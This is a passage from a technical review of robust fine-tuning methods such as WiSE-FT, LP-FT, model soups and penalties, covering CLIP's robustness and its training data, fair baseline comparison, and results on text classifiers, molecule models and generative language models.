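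Fang and colleagues did not identify which property of the data matters. The simplest possibility is that web data contain near copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023) found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch have near duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates, but only 35% of those without similar counterparts.

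They then removed the advantage by deleting every LAION image that was closer to a test image than any ImageNet training image was, measured by distance between CLIP's image vectors. The remaining web data were no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is. They trained new CLIP models from scratch on these data.

Deleting the training images similar to ImageNet Sketch, 8.3 million of about 200 million, lowered accuracy on that test set from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, deleting 5.7 million images lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, accuracy changed by about 0.3 points. An ImageNet-trained model that matched the ImageNet accuracy of the model trained without the similar sketches would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet Sketch, some 30 points below that model's 44.8%. Near copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness.

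The deletions still left many sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats, and a model can learn from those how drawings differ from photographs.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, closed this gap by removing the style itself. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and used most of the labels to train classifiers. At least 7.9% of the images in a deduplicated LAION-400M were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The 2023 study's most heavily pruned data still contained at least 6.4% renditions.

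They trained CLIP models on 57 million images of different kinds and tested them on versions of the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style. The table gives zero-shot accuracy.

| Pretraining data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

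Removing renditions from pretraining cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on natural images. As the last row shows, adding back renditions alone restored the lost accuracy, so the loss was not caused by the filter discarding something else of value. The relative loss stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not have eliminated it.

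Effective robustness also fell only on renditions. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, the model trained only on natural images was much less robust than models trained on ordinary LAION data, but on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A it was as robust. CLIP therefore copes with drawings largely because it has seen drawings, which does not explain its robustness on unusual photographs.

WiSE-FT's gains can be divided in the same way. With the large CLIP model, an equal mixture beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 8.2 points on the two rendition sets and 8.3 points on the three photographic ones. About 40% of the total gain on the five ImageNet shifts therefore came on the rendition sets, whose style pretraining very probably covered. The gains on photographs do not depend on renditions or, judging by the 2023 deletions, on near copies of the test images. They may still depend on other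 kinds of coverage, such as photographs of objects from odd angles.

Both removal studies measured CLIP before fine-tuning, so they test the robustness that WiSE-FT is supposed to preserve and not WiSE-FT itself.

### How well the baseline was tuned

A gain over ordinary fine-tuning also depends on how well the ordinary model was tuned. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests with CLIP ViT-B/16, raising the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 increased accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but reduced it by 8 under shift. People who choose hyperparameters by ImageNet accuracy alone will therefore tend to pick a less robust model, which leaves mixing more room to improve robustness.

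An equal mixture beat ordinary fine-tuning of this model by 9.2 points under shift, but much of that gain may depend on the baseline's learning rate. Lowering the rate from 0.00003 to 0.000003 barely changed ImageNet accuracy but changed accuracy under shift by as much as 8 points. If the baseline were 8 points better, most of the gain would disappear. Some would remain, because none of the learning rates, training lengths or penalties tested matched the best mixtures. Mixing also worked well at the higher learning rate, so users can avoid tuning the learning rate, which they can't do using ImageNet accuracy.

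Only another form of averaging did as well. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights, retaining a share d of the old average at each step. If the average starts from the pretrained weights θ₀, then after T steps it equals

dᵀ · θ₀ + (1 − dᵀ) · (weighted average of the weights during training)

where dᵀ is d multiplied by itself T times. With d = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, the pretrained weights still count for 37%. This is WiSE-FT with α = 0.63, applied to the averaged weights. A baseline that uses such an average already contains much of the method under test.

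The optimiser also matters, as it did for ImageNet-RIB's large losses. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) compares optimisers on seven pretrained models and five shifts. Average accuracy on the shifted data was 71.9% with SGD and 76.0% with AdamW. Freezing the first layer, which holds under 1% of the weights in a standard vision transformer, raised SGD's average to 76.7%. Many published robustness gains are smaller than this difference.

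Chance matters much less. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeats the standard fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 with three random seeds, and the average score under shift was 53.7% with a standard deviation of 0.04 points. The same baseline varies more between papers, from 52.8% in Kim and colleagues' tests to 54.8% in Goyal and colleagues'. A lead of a point or two over a number copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence. Morelli and colleagues copied several of their baselines from other papers. Differences between papers could explain their method's much smaller lead over CaRot, but not its lead of more than 5 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the ImageNet shifts.

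### Choosing the mixing coefficient

WiSE-FT adds a setting, the mixing weight α between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Trying many values of α on the shifted test set and reporting the best result uses test labels that a real user wouldn't have. The choice also reveals something about the shift, since a low α means that the pretrained model suits the test images better. On the video frames of YTBB-Robust, choosing α this way scores 6.3 points higher than an equal mixture, and nearly all of that gain comes from finding out that the model was better before fine-tuning.

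Wortsman and colleagues published results for 21 values of α, so we can compare different rules for choosing α. The table gives a range where several values tie.

| Rule for choosing α | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, five shifts | ViT-L/14@336px, ImageNet | ViT-L/14@336px, five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing (α = 1) | 81.3 | 53.8 | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Highest ImageNet accuracy | 82.6 | 59.8–61.4 | 87.1 | 74.9–76.0 |
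| Fixed at 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Highest accuracy under shift | 80.5 | 63.5 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

Choosing α on the shifted sets gives a score only half a point higher than fixing it at 0.5, so leakage cannot explain the main result. The same holds on FMoW and iWildCam, where the best α scores 0.2 and 0.3 points higher than 0.5.

The fixed value is not entirely free of bias, however, because Wortsman and colleagues recommend it for coming close to the best in their own experiments. In other studies, the best value has ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. Choosing the value by ImageNet accuracy avoids the problem. Goyal and colleagues chose it this way, using held-out images, and *DaWin* (2024) describes the same rule. In the table, this rule still gives a gain of at least 6 points over ordinary fine-tuning, close to the 6.5 points that Goyal and colleagues measured. That gain is probably the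 fairest single estimate of what mixing adds to a baseline tuned on ImageNet.

Leakage can be much worse elsewhere. *What Does LOL Measure?* (2026) tests how much using the test set to choose which saved version of a model to keep raises the scores of models that brighten dark photographs. The scores rose by at most 0.16 decibels on a benchmark whose test images resembled the training images, but by 0.92 and 2.03 decibels in two runs on a benchmark with a shift. In the shifted case, the chosen version scored about 3 decibels lower on validation images than the best version. Researchers therefore have the most to gain from choosing on the test set when they are testing robustness.

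### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can tune on shifted data without leakage if the data are separate from the test set and available to every method. *WILDS* (2020) supplies such validation sets for FMoW and iWildCam. For ordinary training, tuning on them gave similar or slightly better test results than tuning on reference data. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) follows this practice and also gives each method the same budget of 10 tuning runs. Equal budgets matter because researchers usually give their own new method more attention than the baseline.

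Researchers testing a robust fine-tuning method should include low learning rates and a suitable optimiser in the baseline's hyperparameter search, and should fix the rule for choosing α beforehand. They should report raw accuracy on each test set for the original model, the model after standard fine-tuning and the model produced by the robust method. An average over five shifts hides the difference between results on drawings and photographs, and effective robustness alone doesn't show which reference was used.

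The hardest requirement is knowing what pretraining covered. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues have released their models trained only on natural images. Fine-tuning those models on ImageNet, with and without WiSE-FT, and testing them on sketches would show directly whether mixing helps with a style the pretrained model had hardly seen.

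## Text and molecule classifiers

Most text classifiers start from an encoder such as BERT, which Google trained on plain text to predict hidden words. BERT turns a sentence into a vector, but it has no pretrained final layer for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Researchers therefore add a final layer with random weights and fine-tune the whole network. This means WiSE-FT has no working original classifier to mix with the fine-tuned one. Researchers can still mix two fine-tuned models, or mix only the encoders and keep the fine-tuned final layer, but neither mixture includes a classifier that worked before fine-tuning.

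The shifts also differ. Many text tests involve misleading cues rather than new visual styles. For example, a word may predict the right answer in the training data but not in the test data.

### Text classifiers that learn different rules

Juneja and colleagues studied barriers between text classifiers on three tasks. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In QQP, it decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical. They compared 100 models each for MNLI and QQP and 48 for CoLA. All the models started from the same BERT weights, and within each task they differed only in random seed.

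For MNLI, the shifted test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat." A classifier that only checks for shared words would accept both. Another part of HANS tests whole phrases, such as "the dog barked," which appears in "If the dog barked, the cat ran" but is not implied by it.

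Juneja and colleagues interpolated between pairs of models in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss on reference data at each step. Their convexity gap is the largest barrier between any two points on the line, so it also detects a barrier that covers only part of the line. On MNLI and QQP, the models fell into two groups, with small gaps within each group and large gaps between them. On CoLA, one model was separate from the other 47. The table gives each group's average score, multiplied by 100.

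| Task | Test data | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Reference | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| MNLI | HANS, shared words | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | Reference | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP, reordered words | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | Reference | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| CoLA | Sentences from other linguistics papers | 53.7 | 57.6 |

The two MNLI groups nearly tie on reference data but differ by 20 points on HANS. Both score below the 50% that guessing would give on these HANS pairs, so both relied on shared words, and the smaller group did so almost always. But the larger group's models tended to do worse on the phrase test, so the two groups seem to have learned different shortcuts. The evidence for this comes mainly from MNLI, since the QQP groups differ by only about a point under shift.

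The QQP groups remained separate with more training. Some models near the boundary moved into the larger group, while models in the middle of either group moved closer to its centre.

A soup that combines models from both groups may therefore land on a barrier, and Juneja and colleagues suggest this is why Wortsman and colleagues' soups helped less with text than with images. Averaging within one group avoids the barrier but may keep the shortcut. Mixtures within the weaker MNLI group had a lower loss on HANS than their endpoints, but not consistently higher accuracy, so they may mostly have been less confident in the same wrong answers. On CoLA, the outlier was the best model under shift, and a soup of all 48 models would have diluted whatever it had learned. However, a single model's result could also be due to chance.

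The experiments tested only paths between pairs of fine-tuned models, not WiSE-FT's path from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones. The grouping also depends on the pretrained model. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, did better on HANS and showed no clear groups, although its barriers were about as high as BERT's.

LP-FT made BERT's barriers much smaller, probably because every run began full fine-tuning with nearly the same final layer. It changed the HANS scores only slightly. It also made the models more alike, which leaves less to gain from averaging them.

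### Broader text shifts in BOSS

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that many earlier robustness tests for text models involved hardly any distribution shift. They fine-tuned T5, a Google text model, on Amazon product reviews. It scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, which were supposed to be the shifted test set.

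The BOSS benchmark has five tasks, each with one reference dataset and three shifted ones. The shifted datasets come from different sources and have low measured similarity to the reference set, and selection favored those on which the fine-tuned model did worst. For sentiment, the shifted datasets are film-review sentences, on which the model scored 75.2%, tweets (49.9%), and DynaSent (47.4%), which includes sentences people wrote to fool sentiment classifiers.

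A drawback of this way of choosing is that a model may do badly on a dataset because the dataset's labels follow different conventions, which no method for preserving pretrained abilities can fix. On two of the three shifted inference sets, ordinary fine-tuning scored 36% and 37%, close to chance for three classes.

Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with five robustness methods. FreeLB performed best. It adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the word vectors during training. The last two columns of the table average the scores on the three shifted sets.

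| Task | Reference data | Shifted data | Reference score, ordinary | Shifted score, ordinary | Shifted score, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | DynaSent, tweets, film reviews | 90.9 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Toxic comments | Civil Comments | Altered comments, implicit hate, machine-written text | 87.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| Inference | MNLI | Adversarial pairs, contracts, machine-written pairs | 89.4 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
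| Finding names | Wikipedia | News, legal text, social media | 79.9 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Answering questions | Wikipedia | Adversarial questions, news, quiz questions | 93.1 | 50.8 | 51.9 |

Across all 15 shifted sets, FreeLB averaged 55.2, compared with 54.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly half of that small gain came from one set, AdvCivil, which consists of comments altered by automated attacks. Focal loss, which gives difficult examples more weight, and label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, both averaged slightly less than ordinary fine-tuning. An ensemble method meant to counter known biases lowered the score on every set it could be applied to except the tweets.

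The comparison shows that a gain of even two or three points on these shifts would be unusual. It provides no evidence about WiSE-FT, LP-FT, model soups or proximity penalties, because none of the five methods keeps a model near its pretrained state.

Effective robustness is also harder to measure on BOSS, because the relation between reference and shifted accuracy varies by task. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training length, and the number of training examples and trainable weights. The relation was roughly linear for sentiment analysis and named-entity recognition, as with ImageNet. On question answering, as reference accuracy rose, shifted accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly. On MNLI's adversarial pairs it fell before it rose, and on AdvCivil it fell steadily.

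Yuan and colleagues suggest that the question-answering models learned shortcuts first and the task later. If so, a method that holds a model close to its pretrained weights might stop its learning while it still relies on shortcuts. The usual worry with CLIP is the opposite, that too much fine-tuning destroys useful abilities.

Larger models may have more robustness to preserve during fine-tuning. Without any fine-tuning, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.5% on DynaSent, 27 points above the fine-tuned T5 model, but it scored 5 points below T5 on Amazon reviews. CLIP similarly has lower reference accuracy but better accuracy under shift before fine-tuning than after. The three-billion-parameter T5 did not show this pattern, as it was much worse on all three sentiment shifts before fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues warn that the large models' pretraining data may have included the test sets.

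### Training the final layer first

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tested LP-FT on RoBERTa-base and proposed another reason why it changes features so little. They approximate fine-tuning as one small step from the starting weights. For an input x, the step changes the features by

change in features = η · Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

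Here η is the learning rate and V₀ is the final layer at the start. For each training example xᵢ, δᵢ is the gap between the correct label and the model's predicted probabilities, and K(x, xᵢ) measures how much a step on xᵢ affects the features of x.

Kumar and colleagues emphasised that linear probing makes δᵢ small. Tomihari and Sato point out that it also makes the final layer, V₀, large. If V₀ is ten times larger, the features change ten times as much per step, but the output changes a hundred times as much, because computing it multiplies the features by V₀ again. The features therefore need to move only a tenth as far to produce the same change in output. On Amazon reviews, linear probing increased the size of V₀ from about 1 to 120.

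They fine-tuned on 3,000 Amazon reviews and tested on the three sentiment shifts from BOSS. They also compared against LoRA. Scores are accuracies in percent, and the last column shows how far, on average, the features of Amazon reviews moved from their pretrained values.

| Method | Amazon (reference) | DynaSent | Tweets | Film reviews | Average of the shifts | Feature movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
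| Linear probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 49.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 | 56.4 | 19.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 57.1 | 2.3 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 11.6 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 | 54.8 | 2.2 |

LP-FT reduced feature movement by 88% but raised average accuracy under shift by only 0.7 points. Scores on individual shifted sets varied by about 1 to 3 points between random seeds, so the gain could be chance. LoRA moved the features five times as far as LP-FT and did better under shift, and adding linear probing before LoRA lowered its average by 3.5 points. Tomihari and Sato conclude that LP-FT improves robustness, but their results fit better with the view that keeping RoBERTa's features in place matters little for this task.

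The condition that pretraining supplies good features probably does not hold here. Linear probing, which relies entirely on the pretrained features, scored 5.6 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on Amazon reviews and 6.5 points lower on shifted text. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the features of shifted text moved 87% to 95% as far as those of Amazon reviews. As with the MoCo model, this does not fit Kumar and colleagues' simplified theory.

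Tomihari and Sato tested LP-FT on eight other text tasks. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on five, tied on one and lost on two. These tests used only reference data, so they measure how well LP-FT learns a task, not how well it handles a shift.

### Mixing fine-tuned text models

Barriers do not appear in every kind of text model. In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 Large, a text generator, one on positive film reviews and one on negative ones. As they moved from the negative model's weights to the positive model's, the generated text became steadily more positive, while its grammar and fluency scores stayed about the same. But mixing the weights of two small, separately pretrained models destroyed their ability to write.

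A low learning rate may explain why the first pair mixed so well. Rofin and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001, a twentieth of the rate Juneja and colleagues used, so the weights had less opportunity to diverge. They measured sentiment, fluency and grammar rather than accuracy under distribution shift, so their result shows that a connected path can exist between language models, but not that mixing makes a model more robust.

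*Cordyceps@LT-EDI* (Ninalga, 2023) uses a multilingual model in place of the missing zero-shot classifier. The method first fine-tunes this model to detect homophobic and transphobic comments in five languages, then fine-tunes a copy for each language and mixes it with the multilingual model. Both models can therefore do the task before they are mixed, as WiSE-FT requires. On the standard test sets, no mixture beat the better of its two component models by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

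Ninalga reports much larger gains on new random splits of the data. For English, the two separate models scored 0.57 and 0.58, while the mixture scored 0.94. Ninalga attributes the gap to label proportions that differed between the training and test data. Random splits should rarely make the proportions differ that much, and the same kinds of model had scored 0.93 on the standard English test, so a fault in the evaluation seems at least as likely.

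### Molecules

*RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison outside images and text. It benchmarks six models that treat a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. Three were pretrained with self-supervision, which doesn't require measured properties. Mole-BERT, for example, learned partly by predicting hidden atoms. The other three, including Graphium-Toy, learned to predict known properties.

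The benchmark has eight classification tasks, such as predicting toxicity, and four regression tasks, such as predicting how well a molecule dissolves. Besides a random split, it uses two kinds of shift. A scaffold split tests on molecules with different core structures from those in training, and a size split orders molecules by size before dividing them.

Several of the eight methods appeared in the image tests. The others include surgical fine-tuning, which trains only some layers of the encoder; a feature penalty, which discourages changes to the molecule's representation; and BSS, which suppresses the weakest directions in the features. The table gives the average AUC on the eight classification tasks with all the training data. AUC is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

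| Method | Mole-BERT, scaffold | Mole-BERT, size | Graphium-Toy, scaffold | Graphium-Toy, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.8 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| Linear probing | 71.5 | 69.0 | 73.0 | 69.2 |
| Surgical fine-tuning | 73.3 | 72.7 | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| LP-FT | 72.7 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 73.6 | 72.3 | 74.3 | 72.9 |
| L2-SP | 73.1 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| Feature penalty | 71.6 | 69.4 | 75.5 | 70.7 |
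| BSS | 73.3 | 71.6 | 70.3 | 67.4 |

WiSE-FT changes scores by −0.2 to +0.5 points, compared with gains of 8 or 9 points for CLIP on the ImageNet shifts. LP-FT is never clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning. Surgical fine-tuning leads by about 2 points with Graphium-Toy, but its published scores there do not vary across five random seeds, which is odd for a method that trains network layers.

The feature penalty's effect depends on what pretraining covered. Graphium-Toy was pretrained on Tox21, a toxicity dataset closely related to the ClinTox task. On ClinTox's scaffold split, the penalty raised Graphium-Toy's score from 81.3 to 90.1 but lowered Mole-BERT's from 77.7 to 70.7. On the HIV task, which is unrelated to Graphium-Toy's pretraining, the penalty lowered that model's score by 2.8 points on the scaffold split and 14.2 on the size split. However, it also lowered Graphium-Toy's score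 by 3.5 points on ClinTox's size split, so related pretraining did not guarantee a benefit.

WiSE-FT often increased error on regression tasks. With Mole-BERT, it did so for three of the four properties under both shifts. For solubility, the typical error rose from 1.13 to 1.26 with the scaffold split and from 1.42 to 1.81 with the size split. Liu and colleagues suggest that regression needs finer detail from the new data than classification does.

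How they applied WiSE-FT may also matter. They interpolated only the encoder weights and kept the fine-tuned final layer, which then received features it had not been trained on. If this makes every prediction too high by the same amount, the regression error grows but the molecules' ranking, and therefore the AUC, does not change.

L2-SP suited regression better when training data were scarce. Liu and colleagues show that it also produces a kind of mixture. For a single weight with pretrained value θ₀ and best fine-tuned value θ₁, suppose the training loss is (h/2)(θ − θ₁)² and the penalty is (δ/2)(θ − θ₀)². The sum is smallest at

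θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α = h/(h + δ)

The number h measures how much the new task depends on that weight. L2-SP therefore leaves weights with a large h near their fine-tuned values and moves those with a small h back towards their pretrained values, while WiSE-FT uses the same α for every weight.

Liu and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called DWiSE-FT and tested it on Mole-BERT. With 50 training molecules and a random split, DWiSE-FT, L2-SP and WiSE-FT all predicted solubility with errors between 1.37 and 1.38. With the size split, DWiSE-FT's error was 1.49, compared with 2.39 for L2-SP and 2.62 for WiSE-FT. The advantage appeared only under shift, so it looks like a gain in robustness rather than in overall accuracy. However, DWiSE-FT did no better than L2-SP on two of the other three properties with the size split.

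Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods ranked similarly across models with the same type of pretraining. Mixing and L2-SP tended to suit self-supervised models, especially with few training examples, while surgical fine-tuning and the feature penalty tended to suit models pretrained to predict properties. One self-supervised model, MoleculeSTM, learned by matching molecules to text descriptions, much as CLIP matches images to captions. It followed the same broad pattern as the self-supervised models trained without text, which is some evidence that matching to text is not what makes mixing useful.

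### Which methods carry over

LP-FT is easy to use on text and molecules, but its large benefit on images did not carry over. The benefit of WiSE-FT carried over weakly to molecule classification and poorly to regression with self-supervised models. Penalties sometimes helped, but the right kind depended on the pretraining and the task, so one cannot choose a penalty from its ImageNet results. These results favour the view that the gains depend on what a particular model has learned in pretraining.

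Model soups remain largely untested on shifted text. The loss barriers between BERT models are a reason to expect soups to work poorly there, but RoBERTa models do not form clear groups, so the problem could change with better pretraining. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the HANS experiments or compared these methods on BOSS with larger classifiers.

WiSE-FT has not had a fair test on text classifiers either, because they lack a zero-shot classifier. A natural language inference model could supply one, since even without training on sentiment it can judge whether a review implies "this review is positive". Fine-tuning such a model on Amazon reviews, interpolating between its original and fine-tuned weights, and testing the result on BOSS would be much closer to the CLIP experiments.

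## Language models that write answers

A generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, writes its answers as text. Given suitable instructions, it can attempt most tasks before any fine-tuning. It therefore gives WiSE-FT a working original model to mix with the fine-tuned one, which text classifiers like BERT do not.

Papers on language models use the word "preservation" for three different outcomes. Suppose developers fine-tune a chatbot on school mathematics. They might then measure:

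- **Old benchmark scores:** whether the chatbot still translates or answers trivia questions as well as before.
- **Performance on new versions of the task:** whether it can solve unfamiliar mathematics, such as competition problems. This is the closest match to accuracy under shift in the image studies.
- **General behaviour:** whether it still avoids giving harmful advice when a user asks about something else.

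### The alignment tax

After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot on example conversations (instruction tuning) and then train it to give answers that people prefer. This preference training can lower scores on ordinary language tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured it on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. Starting from an instruction-tuned version, they repeated three steps:

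1. Have the model write 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts.
2. Keep the answer to each prompt that a reward model scores highest.
3. Fine-tune the model on those answers.

As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

The researchers compared several remedies: early stopping, penalties on distance from the starting weights, a penalty on changes to the outputs, LoRA, a moving average of the weights, and interpolation between the weights from before and after preference training. Every remedy reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward somewhat. Interpolation offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also beat a KL penalty under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A later method, WARP, builds this kind of averaging into reinforcement learning.

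Replay, which mixes some of the original pretraining text into the new training data, did better than interpolation on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The largest amount tested, about 1.6 billion tokens (word pieces), was only about 0.1% of the pretraining text, so it may not have covered some abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), however, reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models.

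To explain why interpolation works, Lin and colleagues extended the earlier theory about averaging models that rely on different features. Suppose each of two models relies on n features, n₀ of them shared, and each feature fails with probability p. Averaging the models then helps more when their tasks are similar than when they are unrelated, and the difference is

F(√2 · (1 − p) · n / √(n + n₀)) − F((1 − p) · √n)

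where F is an increasing function. If the models share all their features, n₀ equals n and the difference is zero. If they share none, the first expression in brackets is √2 times the second. Averaging should therefore help most where two tasks need similar information but the models have learned different cues.

The researchers expected this to happen in the early layers, which represent basic features such as word meanings. When they averaged only the early layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They then developed a version with separate mixing coefficients for early, middle and late layers. On the chatbot Zephyr-7B-β, it raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, but the benchmark scores improved without a loss of preferred behaviour.

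### Repairing losses without discarding gains

Fine-tuning can badly damage unrelated abilities. In *ReasonCACHE* (2026), fine-tuning LLaMA-2 7B on mathematics substantially lowered its scores on trivia and two common-sense benchmarks. But fine-tuning can also raise scores on other benchmarks. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on seven tasks, then tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell and 55 rose by at least three points, and the other 41 changed by less.

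Simply restoring the original model would repair the 30 losses but discard the 55 gains. Abro and Tahir therefore used one measure for benchmarks that fell and another for those that rose:

losses healed = (repaired score − fine-tuned score) / (original score − fine-tuned score)

gains kept = (repaired score − original score) / (fine-tuned score − original score)

If fine-tuning lowers a score from 80 to 60 and a repair raises it to 75, the repair recovers 75% of the loss. If the scores of models that mix the original and fine-tuned models always lay on a straight line between those two models' scores, the percentage of the loss recovered and the percentage of the fine-tuning gain kept would add up to 100. A higher total means the method does better than partly undoing the fine-tuning.

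| Method | Losses healed (%) | Gains kept (%) | Score kept on the fine-tuned task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| L1 penalty on weight changes | 79.3 | 38.7 | 98.6 |
| LoRA | 85.8 | 4.7 | 94.9 |
| V-SoftMask | 14.3 | 94.7 | 99.6 |
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |

WiSE-FT's total is 132, so it does more than trade new abilities for old ones. LoRA reduces the losses more than WiSE-FT does, but its total is only 91, which suggests that it mostly limits any change outside the fine-tuned task. V-SoftMask, which slows changes to the parts of the network that seem most important for existing abilities, keeps nearly all the gains but does little to reduce the losses.

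DG-Hard, Abro and Tahir's own method, has the highest total, 154. It splits the change in each weight matrix into components of different strengths and removes the weak ones. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. Abro and Tahir assume that the task produces a few strong components and that random variation in training produces many weak ones. WiSE-FT instead shrinks every component by the same proportion.

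Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid mixing weights altogether in *HyperRepair*. They argue that using one set of modified weights for every input can force a trade-off between general and specialised abilities, so they leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and add a small network that corrects its output, mainly on general prompts. In their main test on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, this recovered 93.4% of the original models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on the tasks they were fine-tuned for.

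A simpler approach is to show the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which then writes the final answer. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 pairs of models. General scores stayed within 2.2 points of the original models' on average, and the loss on two specialised benchmarks, in mathematics and programming, was about 2 points. Users have to run two models, but the results show that it is possible to keep old abilities alongside new ones without limiting how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

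### Reasoning and repeated attempts

Fine-tuning on mathematics can also make a model's answers less varied. This matters when a user samples many answers and then picks one by vote or with a scoring model. If a model solves a problem with probability ρ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. With four attempts at a problem, it has about a 94% chance of getting at least one correct answer. Another model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its average accuracy on one attempt is also 50%, but extra attempts do not help it.

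Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that long fine-tuning pushes models towards the second pattern. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on rephrased mathematics problems for ten epochs (passes through the data). Single-attempt accuracy kept improving, but Pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell.

Averaging the weights from after the first epoch with the latest weights largely solved the problem. The averaged model matched or exceeded the latest model's single-attempt accuracy, and Pass@k nearly recovered. On the MATH500 benchmark, choosing among many answers worked 5% to 7% better with the averaged model than with the final Gemma model. Sampling more randomly also made the answers more varied, but lowered average accuracy. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching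 higher accuracy with less data.

Most of these tests used the same kind of problems as the training data. In the exception, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a general set of mathematics, science and programming questions and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Mixing the weights from the third and final epochs again improved both measures. However, both sets of weights came from the fine-tuning run, not the original model, so the method is closer to a model soup than to standard WiSE-FT. The gain is evidence that averaging helps, but only weak evidence that the pretrained model had abilities worth restoring.

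Other evidence about new versions of a fine-tuned task is scarce and mixed. With PaliGemma, which writes answers to questions about images, WiSE-FT did worse under shift than ordinary fine-tuning. *UnIVAL* (Shukor, Dancette and colleagues, 2023) reports better generalization from interpolating between versions of a small multimodal model fine-tuned on different tasks. *PriFT* (2026) keeps the pretrained model's influence in another way, using its predictions to weight each token during fine-tuning.

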